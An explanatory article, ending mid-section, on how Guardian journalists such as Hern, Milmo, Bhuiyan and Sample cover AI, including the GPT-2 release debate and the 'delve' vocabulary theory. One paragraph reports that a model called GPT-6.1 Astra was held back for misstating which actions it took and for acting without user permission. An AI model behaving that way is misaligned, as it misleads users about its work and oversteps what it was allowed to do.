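# The Guardian's technology and science journalists and their coverage of AI

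## The five journalists and their beats

The Guardian is a British daily newspaper with newsrooms in London, the United States and Australia, and its website is free to read. Many of its journalists report on artificial intelligence (AI). Five of them are Alex Hern, UK technology editor until 2024; Dan Milmo, global technology editor from about 2021; Blake Montgomery, hired as US technology editor in 2023; Johana Bhuiyan, a senior technology reporter and editor who investigates surveillance; and Ian Sample, the science editor.

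At the Guardian, Hern, Milmo and Montgomery covered the technology industry, Bhuiyan covered surveillance, and Sample covered science. All five came to AI through these wider beats, and none had AI as a separate one. The career details below come from what employers, event organisers, interviewers and the trade press have published about the journalists, not from the Guardian's own pages.

### The technology desk in London

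Hern began as a blogger. He told the newspaper trade body Newsworks in 2021 that he wrote for Left Foot Forward, a left-wing British politics site, in the early 2010s before the New Statesman, a political weekly, hired him to run its economics blog. He moved to the Guardian in about 2013. AI Speakers Agency, which books him for events, says in its profile *Alex Hern* that he started at the paper as a technology reporter, became a technology features writer and then led the coverage as UK technology editor. The profile does not include dates for these roles.

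Hern covered technology broadly. *Guardian tech editor Hern is departing* (Roush, 2024) lists malware on mobile devices, privacy on social media, cyber security, virtual reality, search engine algorithms and AI among his subjects. He won Technology Journalist of the Year at the 2020 Press Awards for work that included stories on TikTok's moderation guidelines and on what he described to Newsworks as Apple "spying on users of Siri". Apple's voice assistant depends on speech recognition, so the award was partly for reporting on an AI product, though few readers would have called it that in 2020.

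Hern left the Guardian after 11 years, according to Roush's notice of 3 September 2024 on a trade site for business journalists. He had covered AI there as one of many subjects. He is now AI writer at The Economist, with a focus on the science and technology of the field, according to *Alex Hern*, a speaker page on SXSW London's site.

Milmo has been at the paper much longer. He joined in 2000 and held posts as industrial editor, media business editor and deputy business editor, he wrote in the biography on London Tech Week's *Dan Milmo*, a conference page for June 2025. As global technology editor, he added, he had covered everything "from the rise of generative AI to all things Elon Musk-related". (Generative AI is the kind that produces text, images or other content.)

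The date he took that post is less certain. *Dan Milmo*, an entry on the membership site Live Forever Club, gives September 2021 as the date of his appointment and lists an earlier spell as transport correspondent. The site has no connection to the newspaper and is a weak source for the date, although nothing in Milmo's own account contradicts it. His title in 2025 is also unclear. The conference organisers billed him as "Technology Business Editor" above a biography in which he called himself global technology editor, and Live Forever Club still used the older title on 1 July 2025. He is a business journalist by background, and the subjects that Live Forever Club lists for him (Apple, Musk, OpenAI, cyber security, regulation) are mostly companies and the rules that govern them.

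Robert Booth now holds Hern's old title of UK technology editor at the Guardian, according to the Orwell Foundation, a British charity that awards prizes for political writing. He had spent years covering social affairs. As social affairs correspondent he covered care workers, poverty, homelessness and the Covid-19 inquiry, and he reported on the Grenfell Tower fire and its aftermath, according to Bridgehead Communications' *Robert Booth*, a profile from a firm that monitors health coverage. Live Forever Club's *Robert Booth* still listed him in the social affairs post on 30 August 2024, four days before the notice of Hern's departure. This timing is consistent with Booth succeeding Hern directly, but none of these profiles describes him as Hern's replacement or gives the date of his appointment, and someone else may have held the post in between.

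Booth's technology coverage reflects his earlier beat. Bridgehead Communications lists 12 of his articles from September 2025 to July 2026. Four concern the contract between the data company Palantir and the National Health Service (NHS), and three concern the safety of chatbot users, mostly young people. The firm scans only for health and social care topics, so the list cannot show how much he writes about anything else. In these articles Booth, the UK technology editor, treats AI as a matter of public services, whereas Hern treated it as one consumer technology among several.

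The Guardian also has technology reporters in London, and by 2023 their job explicitly included covering AI. Hibaq Farah became UK technology reporter in August 2023, nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Ahmed (2023), in *Farah becomes U.K. tech reporter at The Guardian*, listed AI first among the subjects she would cover, before big tech and social media.

### The technology desk in the United States

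Montgomery moved from reporting into editing before joining the Guardian. After earning an English degree at Stanford University, Montgomery worked at the education technology site EdSurge, at BuzzFeed, and then at The Daily Beast. EdSurge's *Blake Montgomery* lists the Daily Beast job as technology reporter. In February 2022 Gizmodo, a technology news site, hired Montgomery as a deputy editor to edit technology news and manage a team of reporters (Ahmed, 2022, *Gizmodo hires Montgomery as deputy editor*). The Guardian hired Montgomery in September 2023. *Guardian hires Montgomery to be US tech editor* (Roush, 2023) gives Montgomery's last Gizmodo title as technology news editor.

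An undated advertisement for the American post, carried by Talking Biz News, describes an editor who works with the US technology reporters on daily coverage and on "enterprise" stories, which a newsroom starts on its own initiative rather than in response to an event. The editor also plans stories with other American teams where technology overlaps with politics, business or culture, and coordinates with the offices in Britain and Australia. The qualities the paper wanted included "a knack for explaining the stakes to our global audience". AI does not appear in the published part of the advertisement.

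Bhuiyan joined the staff two years before Montgomery, with a narrower purpose. Her first job was at Politico in New York, where she covered the media industry and disliked it, she said in Deng's *Q&A*, an interview for the nonprofit newsroom The Objective. In 2014 she moved to BuzzFeed News to cover transportation, which then meant companies such as Uber, and later to the technology site Recode as senior transportation editor. According to the biography on one of her Los Angeles Times articles (2019), she covered transportation for more than four years.

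At the Los Angeles Times, Bhuiyan asked to be a "tech accountability reporter", focusing particularly on civil liberties and the effect of technology companies on people of colour, and the editors agreed. Accountability reporting investigates how powerful companies or public bodies use their power. Bhuiyan has made it her career, and she told Deng that neutrality between unequal parties favours the stronger one.

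Bhuiyan started at the Guardian on 30 August 2021. *Tech accountability reporter Bhuiyan departing LA Times for The Guardian* (Roush, 2021) describes her brief as investigative and enterprise work on how technology helps others to watch marginalised groups: Black and Indigenous people and other people of colour, Muslims, immigrants, people on low incomes and gig workers. Deng later gave her title as senior tech reporter and editor. The brief does not mention AI, which falls within her beat only where a company or agency uses it to watch or sort people. The release of a new language model (an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text) would not be a story for her, though it might become one if a police force or an employer bought the model.

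The desk has since added at least one more reporter with similar interests, Dara Kerr, who joined from National Public Radio in December 2024. Before that, she covered labour at technology companies for The Markup, including the risks that Uber and Lyft drivers take (Roush, 2024, *Guardian hires Kerr as a tech reporter*).

### The science desk

Sample is the only one of the five whose published biographies mention training in scientific research. He has a doctorate in biomedical materials from Queen Mary, University of London, and worked as a journal editor at the Institute of Physics and a journalist at New Scientist before joining the Guardian in 2003, according to *Ian Sample*, his contributor page on the American news site Common Dreams. He started as a science correspondent, and Penguin, which publishes his book *Massive*, still gives him that title. Penguin also notes that the Association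 of British Science Writers named him investigative journalist of the year in 2005.

These biographies do not give the date of Sample's promotion to science editor, but he had the title by the summer of 2018. An Oxford doctoral student who spent that July on the desk named Sample and the science correspondent Hannah Devlin as mentors in an account for the MRC Weatherall Institute of Molecular Medicine. The account is undated, but the student attended the press conference for the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' report on genome editing and reproduction, which the council published in July 2018.

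The student also described how the desk's writers find stories on EurekAlert!, an online service that lets journalists read forthcoming scientific papers under embargo, which means they must hold their stories until the journal publishes. The writers read the paper, interview its authors and consult independent experts, often within a few hours. The student compared consulting these experts with peer review, since their opinions help the desk decide whether a finding deserves a story. AI research reaches the desk easily if it appears in a journal, but much of it is not published in one. A laboratory can announce a new model in a blog post on the day customers can first use it, with no journal setting the timetable.

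### What an editor decides

A reporter finds or accepts a story, chooses whom to call, and writes and signs the article, but readers see little of what an editor does before and after that. According to the student's account, writers on the science desk pitched ideas to a commissioning editor, who took the best to a daily meeting with editors from other desks. Writers wrote their articles only after that meeting. Each article then went through one or more rounds of editing, and sub-editors usually supplied the headline. The question the student heard most often was "what's the top-line?", which meant summarising the whole paper in one sentence. An editor who asks this helps decide which finding leads the article, and editors also reject pitches that readers never see.

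The job titles do not reliably show who assigns stories. British newspapers often give the title of editor to a senior specialist who spends much of the week writing. Hern wrote a weekly newsletter while he was UK technology editor, and Live Forever Club and Bridgehead Communications list bylined articles by Milmo and Booth. The student distinguished the science desk's commissioning editor, whom the account does not name, from the writers who pitched to that editor, so Sample's title does not show that he chose the stories. The assigning duties of Montgomery's job are the best documented of the five, because the advertisement describes them explicitly.

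During her 17 years at the Guardian, Rosie Swash was for a time senior news editor and led coverage across the technology, environment, science and health desks, according to InPublishing's *Wired announces new deputy editor in London*. An editor in that position can decide which desk takes a story that two could cover.

AI constantly produces stories that could belong to either the technology or the science desk. In June 2025 Milmo reported Microsoft's finding that its system diagnosed difficult medical cases better than doctors did, and in April 2026 Booth reported a Harvard trial in which AI outperformed doctors at emergency triage. Sample's desk would normally cover medical findings, but both stories ran under a technology editor's name. Still, the technology desks generally cover companies and their products, with Britain and the United States each covering their own institutions, while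 the science desk covers research in journals. The division matters to readers because a science writer calls an independent researcher almost automatically, while a business journalist is more likely to ask who profits.

The Guardian has also begun to make AI its own beat. Samantha Oltman, a former editor-in-chief of Recode, is AI and work editor and leads Reworked, a year-long American-led series on how employers use AI and what their workers think of it. InPublishing's *The Guardian launches year-long reporting initiative exploring AI, work and power* reported that theguardian.org, in partnership with the Omidyar Network, funds part of the series with philanthropic money, and that the Guardian says it keeps editorial control. The series overlaps with Bhuiyan's interest in gig workers and Kerr's in labour.

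### TechScape

Hern launched TechScape, the Guardian's weekly technology newsletter, in July 2021 (InPublishing, 2021). It was his one outlet that did not depend on a daily news meeting. Sixteen months before ChatGPT's release, the first issue, on 13 July, covered a new AI tool that, according to Newsworks, promised a future of work that might be a mask for intellectual property theft. At the launch, Hern said he looked forward to discussing anything he and his readers found interesting, such as how AI was changing the world and how mesh networking was changing people's homes.

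The newsletter was one of about ten that the Guardian started within a year, part of a plan to replace automated lists of links with original writing. Toby Moses, the head of newsletters, told Kersley (2022), in *Why The Guardian is betting big on newsletters and ignoring click-throughs*, that he had tried to stop the paper judging newsletters by how many readers clicked through to the website. In Byrne's *Newsletters*, he stressed the author's personal voice and gave TechScape as an example. Replies to nearly all the single-author newsletters go straight to the author. Hern, who had started on a blog, told Newsworks that the form was "very close to what blogging could have become" without social media.

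TechScape's readership is unknown. In 2022 the Guardian claimed more than a million subscribers across all 50 of its newsletters, and Moses told Byrne that it is hard to see what readers do after they open an email. A newsletter column can circulate widely among people who work in technology while barely showing up in the figures.

Montgomery, the US technology editor, later took over writing the newsletter, which moved it from the London desk to the American one. The change added a signed weekly column to Montgomery's work commissioning and editing stories.

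## News reports on AI research, company announcements and expert warnings

Much AI journalism begins when a laboratory publishes a paper, a company announces a product or a prominent scientist gives a warning. The journalist explains the news, asks other people about it and decides how seriously readers should take it, but can rarely repeat the experiment. For example, on 14 February 2019 Hern reported on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had built and declined to release in full. Researchers argued publicly about how the press had covered the announcement, and OpenAI later published evidence about the danger it had warned of.

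### What OpenAI held back

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in a blog post, *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. OpenAI had trained it on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. Given an opening line, it could continue in the same style for a page or more.

OpenAI released a much smaller version, a technical paper and the code for generating text. It withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It feared people would use large language models "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", and listed misleading news articles, impersonation, faked social media posts and spam among the likely abuses.

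The company called the partial release an experiment, wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today", and acknowledged that some researchers could build the same thing themselves. It hoped the delay would limit how many organisations did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences. VentureBeat reported that two of the company's researchers, Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage, said in a later discussion that they were not highly confident people would put the model to more good uses than bad ones.

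The post also contained details that made GPT-2 seem less alarming. OpenAI had chosen the published samples by hand. The model produced reasonable text in about half of its attempts on subjects common in the training data, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus. It could do badly on technical subjects, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

### The Guardian's news report and its column

Hern (2019) reported OpenAI's announcement the same day in *New AI fake text generator may be too dangerous to release*. The full headline ended with "say creators". That attribution and the words "may be" were consistent with OpenAI's uncertainty about its decision, but "too dangerous to release" was stronger than anything in the company's blog post, which cited "concerns about malicious applications". OpenAI's staff may have put it more strongly to reporters.

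Hern may not have written the headline. Sub-editors usually wrote headlines for the Guardian's science desk, and probably for its technology desk too. The article's web address instead refers to an AI backed by Elon Musk that writes convincing news fiction, which suggests that someone at the paper considered leading on Musk. Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 but resigned from it in 2018, according to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's *Can a Computer Ever Learn to Talk?* (2019).

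Many outlets ran the story on the same day because OpenAI had emailed selected journalists in advance under an embargo, according to The Next Web, a technology news site. The Guardian's science writers also work under embargo and use the time to ask independent experts about a paper. Matt Gardner, one of the researchers whose complaints The Next Web collected, wrote on Twitter that journalists had seen the large model but no researcher he knew of had. If he was right, a reporter covering this story could ask outside experts about the method or the risks of fake text, but would have struggled to find one who had tested the full system.

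The Guardian published passages about Brexit that GPT-2 had generated, so readers could judge some of the model's output for themselves. Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, cited them as "especially worrying" in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*. The passages were real evidence of what the model could do, but OpenAI had named Brexit as one of the model's best subjects. Readers therefore saw the model near its best and could not learn from the passages how often it failed.

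The paper also ran a column by Hannah Jane Parkinson, headlined "AI can write just like me. Brace for the robot apocalypse", which is the piece critics of the coverage have tended to remember. In *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues* (2019), the machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton put it first among his examples of a press that had lost its mind. He did not mention Hern's report. He called Parkinson's piece an article and did not distinguish between news and opinion, although columnists have more room than reporters to joke and exaggerate. Readers who saw only the two headlines might not have made the distinction either. Lipton's criticism of the column is not evidence that Hern's report was inaccurate.

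### The complaint about hype

Lipton thought GPT-2 was good but ordinary work. Other groups had published similar language models over the previous year, and he expected any of dozens of strong laboratories to produce something comparable within a month or two. In that case, he could not see what OpenAI achieved by keeping its version private. *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019), a paper on publication norms, cites him for the view that withholding the model was either futile or a way to create hype.

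Lipton also argued that this became news because a ready-made audience wants AI stories whether or not anything important has happened, and overworked journalists meet that demand by using the blogs of famous laboratories as "just-reliable-enough" sources. Most outlets then paraphrase whoever published first. Researchers who have counted AI stories also find that industry dominates them, but Lipton offered no count. He inferred that OpenAI had orchestrated the coverage because the big stories appeared at the same moment as the blog post. The embargo explains that timing, and embargoes are routine, so the timing alone does not show that the company meant to exaggerate.

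Other researchers were harsher. Lipton reported that Anima Anandkumar had accused OpenAI of using the danger as clickbait. Yann LeCun joked on Twitter that every new human can also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop having babies. Lipton was more divided than his title suggests. He agreed that machines able to fabricate realistic text posed some risk to society, and had thought so since 2015, when he trained a model to write fake product reviews in the style of particular reviewers.

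The Next Web instead put most of the blame on OpenAI, because the company's email to journalists was half about GPT-2 and half about the ethics of releasing AI models in general. The site thought OpenAI should have kept the two stories separate. OpenAI's representatives later said they did not know the model to be dangerous but were not sure it was safe. The site thought most of the reporting was "quite deep" but the headlines were not, and it proposed a duller one: "OpenAI improves machine learning model for text generator."

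This distinction is fair, though The Next Web did not count articles or name Hern or the Guardian. It also assumed, without citing a survey, that the public still believed the headlines. Its criticism fits some outlets better than others. Wired's headline, as Lipton quoted it, was "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public". Unlike Wired's, the Guardian's headline used "may" and attributed the claim. Neither headline mentioned that OpenAI regarded its decision as an experiment.

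### The case for an early warning

The day after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, defended the attention it received. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), he granted the critics' technical point that GPT-2 was mainly a larger version of a model OpenAI had published months earlier, but thought they had missed why it was news. He argued that specialists value a new method, while everyone else cares about what a system can now do, and said every layperson he had spoken to was amazed. Howard had been warning about the misuse of language models for some time, and had found that people did not take such warnings seriously until they could see a working system.

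One reader of Lipton's post, the director of a communication and health centre at Northwestern University, made much the same point in a comment. Although he had published papers on machine learning decades earlier, he had not known that computers could produce such long and coherent passages. Lipton replied that he too wanted the public to know the state of the art, but that a splashy press release with a poorly explained policy was the wrong way to tell them.

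Howard's argument for delay came from computer security. A researcher who finds a flaw in software is expected to help others prepare before publishing the details, and an attack that comes without this notice is called a zero-day. To work out how much notice OpenAI had given, he estimated that training a copy of the model would take about 80 graphics processors running for a month and cost roughly $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. He expected at least a couple of months to pass before anyone succeeded. But a government that wanted to influence an election could easily afford this, and the people who might defend against such a campaign would not have the model. Howard wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI should release it.

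Howard was also one of the experts warning about the technology in the press. He had told The Verge, another technology site, that it could fill the web with plausible prose that would "drown out all other speech and be impossible to filter". Quoting a warning like this in a news story can show that a knowledgeable person believes it. Howard's opinion carried weight because he had helped to develop the methods behind these models, but it was a prediction, and he had no measurements of filtering to support it.

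A careful reporter could have checked some of the disputed facts. The critics said that GPT-2 was barely better than earlier models. Zelikman replied with its results on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a long passage. The test measures perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the correct word a higher probability. Although GPT-2's method was old, it scored 8.6, compared with 99 for the previous best system and roughly 1 to 2 for people.

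In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), Hugh Zhang, an editor at The Gradient, disagreed with his magazine's other contributor and asked OpenAI to release the full GPT-2 model. He argued that tools for deception lose most of their power once the public knows about them, and compared the model to Photoshop, which he said does limited harm because everyone knows that people can fake photographs. He also doubted that GPT-2 was much of a threat, and pointed out that the unicorns in OpenAI's showpiece story had a single horn in one sentence and four in the next. Zhang later added a correction saying that he had looked at the wrong set of raw samples, and that the right ones were much closer in quality to the hand-picked ones.

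Zhang wanted the model released and Howard was undecided, but both their arguments depend on the public hearing about the technology early. On this view, the Guardian was right to cover GPT-2 prominently, even if a calmer headline would have worked just as well.

### The staged release

In May 2019, OpenAI dropped its plan to withhold the full model indefinitely. It decided to release larger and larger versions and study the effects of each, a process it called staged release. It published a medium-sized version that month, one about half the size of the full model in August, and the full model in November. Selected research partners had access to the larger versions before the public did.

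The partners tested some of what had been speculation in February. In August OpenAI reported a Cornell University study in which 72 per cent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real New York Times articles. A person had picked some of the samples, as a propagandist would, so the figure partly reflects human selection. In November OpenAI said the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely above the 6.72 of the version already public, and gave this as a reason for releasing the full model. A centre on extremism at the Middlebury Institute had shown that further training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists and other movements. Howard had feared that filtering such text would be impossible. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 per cent of the model's text, but the company considered that too low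 to rely on without other evidence.

In the same post, OpenAI wrote that it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far". This is only moderate evidence against the most alarming headlines, because OpenAI was judging its own decision, the most capable version had not been public during those nine months, and the company acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

The critics had been partly right that others would copy GPT-2. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated it, and OpenAI's report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), lists in its references an article by one team entitled "We replicated gpt-2 because you can too". Yet most of these groups kept their versions private. One independent researcher, Connor Leahy, announced that he would publish his in defiance of OpenAI, then changed his mind after talking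 to the company and others, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Lipton had expected comparable work within a month or two, but the delay lasted longer, partly because other researchers held back.

Opinion stayed divided. CSET wrote in its look back at the year that many machine learning researchers had been critical at the start, while people in AI policy were largely positive. In August, MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), whose headline was at least as alarming as those of February, found the same range of views. Vanya Cohen, who had recreated the model, said that withholding it slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had adopted a staged release for its own model, applauded the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

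When Mitchell wrote about the subject that November, she had little patience for such headlines. She called one from ScienceAlert, about an AI too dangerous to release, "overwrought". Then she gave the half-size model the false statement that vaccines cause autism. After several attempts, it produced a fluent passage of medical falsehoods with links to two real papers unrelated to vaccines or autism. She wrote that she began to understand OpenAI's hesitation. Her test took a few minutes on a public website, which anyone could have done by August, but in February no reporter outside OpenAI's circle had access to a model of that size.

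OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026 because it had "regressed" in two areas. It was not always honest about which actions it had taken, and it went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. These faults in one model's behaviour were a more specific claim than the company's 2019 fear of what people might do with a text generator, and easier to report accurately. Gizmodo told readers under its headline that the model had "mostly just screwed up". But its article, *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), relied on a Wall Street Journal report based at least partly on an interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems, so Gizmodo's readers received OpenAI's own evidence third-hand.

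### Claims about performance

The warning about GPT-2 was a forecast of how other people would behave, which reporters could not have verified in a day. Claims about a system's performance are easier to examine. When Milmo reported in June 2025 that Microsoft's system had diagnosed difficult cases better than doctors, the claim rested on a comparison that others could in principle repeat. A journalist can find out how the company chose the cases and what help the doctors were allowed. But Microsoft was reporting on its own system, and success on difficult cases does not establish how well the system would diagnose ordinary patients. The trial that Booth covered in April 2026 came from Harvard, but it too tested one task, emergency triage.

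Later work by other scientists is often the best check on research results. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2026), says in *From games to biology and beyond* that AlphaFold 2, the laboratory's 2020 system for predicting the three-dimensional structure of proteins, "cracked" a problem that biologists had worked on for 50 years. He is not a neutral judge, but biologists can compare a predicted structure with one measured in an experiment, and DeepMind made its predictions for 200 million proteins freely available. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

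Hassabis's claim that an earlier system, AlphaGo Zero, became "arguably the strongest player in history" at the board game Go is harder to verify. The system learned from random play, without studying human games. A journalist can check how it learned and whom it beat, but the ranking is Hassabis's opinion, and a news report should attribute it to him. The science desk often calls researchers who had no part in the work, which helps with both claims because an outside specialist can tell a reporter which parts of an announcement are measured results and which are the laboratory's opinion of itself.

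## Investigations and newsletter analysis

Journalists have to supply the evidence or explanation themselves in investigations and analytical columns, unlike in reports on announcements. Bhuiyan investigates how companies and public agencies watch people. Hern explained an oddity in ChatGPT's vocabulary in his newsletter in April 2024, and linguists have been testing his explanation since.

### How Bhuiyan works

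"My goal with every story is impact," Bhuiyan told Deng, by which she meant practical help for people harmed by surveillance. She writes partly for readers who may be under the same surveillance without knowing it, and partly for officials who can stop it. She often sends finished articles directly to regulators, which she said had sometimes led to an inquiry or a settlement. She has found that the public takes little interest in surveillance stories about the technology itself, so she focuses on the people it affects.

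Bhuiyan is a Muslim who grew up in New York and lived there in the years after the attacks of 11 September 2001. She said that belonging to a group the authorities have watched helps her notice stories that other reporters miss, and makes sources more willing to talk to her. She does not accept that it makes her biased. In her view, "facts don't mean truth without context". For example, she said that if a strong, armed person attacks a weaker, unarmed one, a reporter who calls this a "clash" sounds neutral but misleads the reader. She similarly objected to the phrase "officer-involved shooting", because journalists who use it are borrowing the language of the police.

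Her example is easy because the reader already knows who attacked whom. Reporters often begin without knowing that, and the conventions of neutrality (asking the other side, reporting its answer fairly, keeping their own opinions out) help keep them from deciding too early. A reporter who hopes a story will lead to a penalty also has a reason to stop looking once the evidence points that way, and the company has a reason to call the result advocacy. The same conventions restrain reporters who sympathize with the police or the company.

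Bhuiyan still keeps objectivity as a standard, which she defines as reporting truthfully, fairly and accurately. She also tells each new employer that her husband works at a large technology company. She disagrees with the conventional view mainly about whether a reporter should give two accounts equal weight when one side has far more power.

### Monitoring immigrants

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) allows some people to live at home while their immigration cases continue if they accept electronic monitoring. ICE pays BI Incorporated, a subsidiary of the private prison company GEO Group, to run the programme. In June 2022 The Markup (2022) reported that more than 80 per cent of the nearly 280,000 people in the programme checked in through BI's phone app, SmartLINK. ICE and BI presented the app as a valuable and unintrusive way to keep track of immigrants.

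In These Times' *The App ICE Forces You To Download* reports that a Guardian investigation found case managers in a round-the-clock call centre tracking as many as 300 people at once, often with too little time for the immigrants they were supposed to help. BI, however, says it provides high-quality case management. The article dates the investigation only to March, probably of 2022, and credits the newspaper rather than a reporter, but Deng lists US data collection on migrants among the topics Bhuiyan covers.

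BI won the contract in 2004 over the Vera Institute of Justice, a nonprofit that helped immigrants find lawyers, translators and medical care. In These Times reported that in a three-year pilot without electronic monitoring, 90 per cent of Vera's clients attended their hearings, compared with 71 per cent of people outside the programme.

The agency's own account also matters, which supports the conventional rules. ICE says on its FAQ page that SmartLINK cannot track people continuously when they install it on their own phones. The phones that BI issued could do so, but ICE says it has not chosen to use that feature. A reporter who assumed that the app tracked everyone all day would have been wrong, and could have avoided the error by asking the agency. However, ICE's statement about the issued phones describes its own policy, which it could change.

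The programme's funding still rose after the investigation, from $443 million to $470 million in the 2024 fiscal year, according to American Immigration Council figures cited by Documented (2025), a New York news site that covers immigrants.

### Amazon drivers' tips

Bhuiyan's reporting on Amazon had a clearer result, though it was not about AI. In their notes to the podcast episode *Fake personas and real surveillance with Johana Bhuiyan*, Khalifa and Khalil (2022) credit her stories about Amazon withholding drivers' tips with leading to "a massive settlement". They recorded the interview in November 2021, less than three months after she joined the Guardian, so she almost certainly reported those stories in an earlier job.

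Amazon repaid the drivers under a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law. The District of Columbia then sued for penalties, arguing that repaying stolen money was not enough. Amazon agreed to pay the District $2.45 million in penalties and $1.5 million in costs, according to the D.C. Office of the Attorney General's *AG Schwalb Secures $3.95 Million from Amazon to Resolve Lawsuit*. Amazon must also tell customers clearly if it uses tips for anything other than increasing drivers' pay.

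The sequence fits Bhuiyan's description of her method, in which a story gives regulators information they can act on. However, the claim that her stories caused the settlement comes from two podcast hosts introducing a guest. Regulators may also have had other sources, such as complaints from drivers.

### Recordings of Peter Thiel

In September 2025 Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, gave four private lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist, the figure whose arrival marks the end times in Christian belief. Recordings leaked, and the Guardian was one of several outlets that obtained the material. *Peter Thiel says Antichrist ‘Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.’*, published by The Nerd Reich, lists the Guardian, Reuters and the Washington Post as having transcripts and publishing stories that confirmed them. The Nerd Reich's writer had also checked transcripts against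 the audio. Fortune (2026) credits the Post with making the lectures a national story. Bhuiyan's part in the coverage is unclear.

Several newsrooms worked from the leaked material, so readers can be fairly confident about what Thiel said, but the outlets disagreed about what mattered in it. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer*, which relied on the Post's audio, led with his suggestion that the Antichrist might resemble a critic of technology, specifically a prominent AI pessimist he had once funded. The libertarian magazine Reason also acquired the recordings. Its *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) described the lectures as "surprisingly libertarian", with warnings about government overreach and a single world state.

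Both accounts can be accurate. Bhuiyan is right that facts need context, but each outlet chose a different context for the same facts, so someone who read only one would have missed a good deal. Long quotations help with this more than a neutral tone does.

The exposure does not seem to have discouraged Thiel. He repeated the lectures in Rome the following March and has co-authored two essays on the subject for First Things, a religious journal, according to Fortune.

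### Montgomery on Meta

There is less independent evidence about Montgomery's analysis. Journalist.net, a directory of journalists, summarises an August 2026 article by Montgomery headlined "Meta's legal jeopardy is growing by the day". In it, Montgomery linked a California trial to cases Meta had already lost in New Mexico and elsewhere. In the California trial, 29 state attorneys general accuse Meta of designing addictive products that harm children. The states want up to $200 billion in damages and limits on features such as infinite scroll.

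Such a piece is useful because it brings together lawsuits that readers would otherwise come across one at a time. The directory is a weak source, since it places Montgomery in the United Kingdom, and readers cannot judge the quality of the analysis from a short summary. The piece is also about the design of social media, with AI at most in the background.

### Hern's explanation of "delve"

Hern's TechScape column of 16 April 2024 was about the word "delve", which people had noticed ChatGPT used unusually often. The American investor Paul Graham wrote on Twitter that seeing the word in an email was a sign that ChatGPT had written it. His post had more than 17 million views, according to Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*. Many Nigerians and other English speakers outside the West objected, because they had learned such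 words at school and used them in formal writing long before chatbots existed.

Hern linked this quarrel to how companies train chatbots. After a language model learns to predict text, paid workers compare pairs of its answers and choose the better one, and further training makes answers like the chosen ones more likely. The best-known version of this process is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Companies often hire the workers in low-wage countries where many people speak English. Hern wrote that "delve" was much more common in Nigerian business English than in England or the United States, and concluded that the workers had passed their vocabulary on to the model.

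Two days later the programmer and blogger Simon Willison summarised the column and called it "a pretty solid theory" (Willison (2024), in *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*). The theory was plausible, but it depended on three separate claims: that human feedback changes a model's vocabulary, that Nigerians use "delve" more than other people do, and that the workers favour the word because of their dialect rather than, say, their age or the way they do the job.

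### Which words, and how often

Juzek and Ward (2024) began *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* by identifying words that ChatGPT overuses. They searched 26.7 million abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, for words that had become much more common between 2020 and 2024. They kept 50 whose rise had no obvious explanation, excluding words such as "omicron". Then they had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from the summaries. Of the 50 words, 21 were also significantly more common in ChatGPT's versions than in the originals. The list counts "delve", "delves", "delved" and "delving" separately. "Delves" had risen from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words.

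To test Hern's explanation, Juzek and Ward looked for the 21 words in the International Corpus of English, a collection of texts from many countries, and found no sign that any one variety of English used them especially often. But the collection has only about a million words for most varieties. In the news and Wikipedia texts they also examined, "delve" appeared between one and three times per million words. At that rate, a national sample would contain the word only a few times, so the result doesn't support Hern's explanation but is only weak evidence against it.

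A later study, Chooi's *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models* (2026), found "delve" and "delves" about four times as often in written Nigerian English as in American English. This agrees with Hern, but the Nigerian figure comes from five occurrences in about 400,000 words, which one or two writers could have produced.

Ugwuanyi used a much larger collection of online news, in which "delve into" was most common in several Asian varieties of English, including those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, rather than in those of Nigeria or Ghana. Ugwuanyi concludes that the evidence does not support Hern's claim. That goes a little too far, because Hern compared Nigeria with England and the United States, and Nigeria could rank below Malaysia and still be ahead of both. Hern was also writing about business English, not news. But the count does show that "delve" is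 not distinctively Nigerian, and Hern had presented the difference as a fact.

### Does human feedback change the vocabulary?

The evidence for this part of Hern's explanation is better, though indirect. OpenAI does not release versions of ChatGPT from before and after the feedback stage, so Juzek and Ward used Meta's Llama 2, which exists as a base model and as a chat model with fine-tuning and RLHF. They measured how predictable a text was to each model using per-word entropy, −(1/L) Σ p(x) log p(x), where L is the length of the text and p(x) is the probability the model gives a word. A lower value means a more predictable text.

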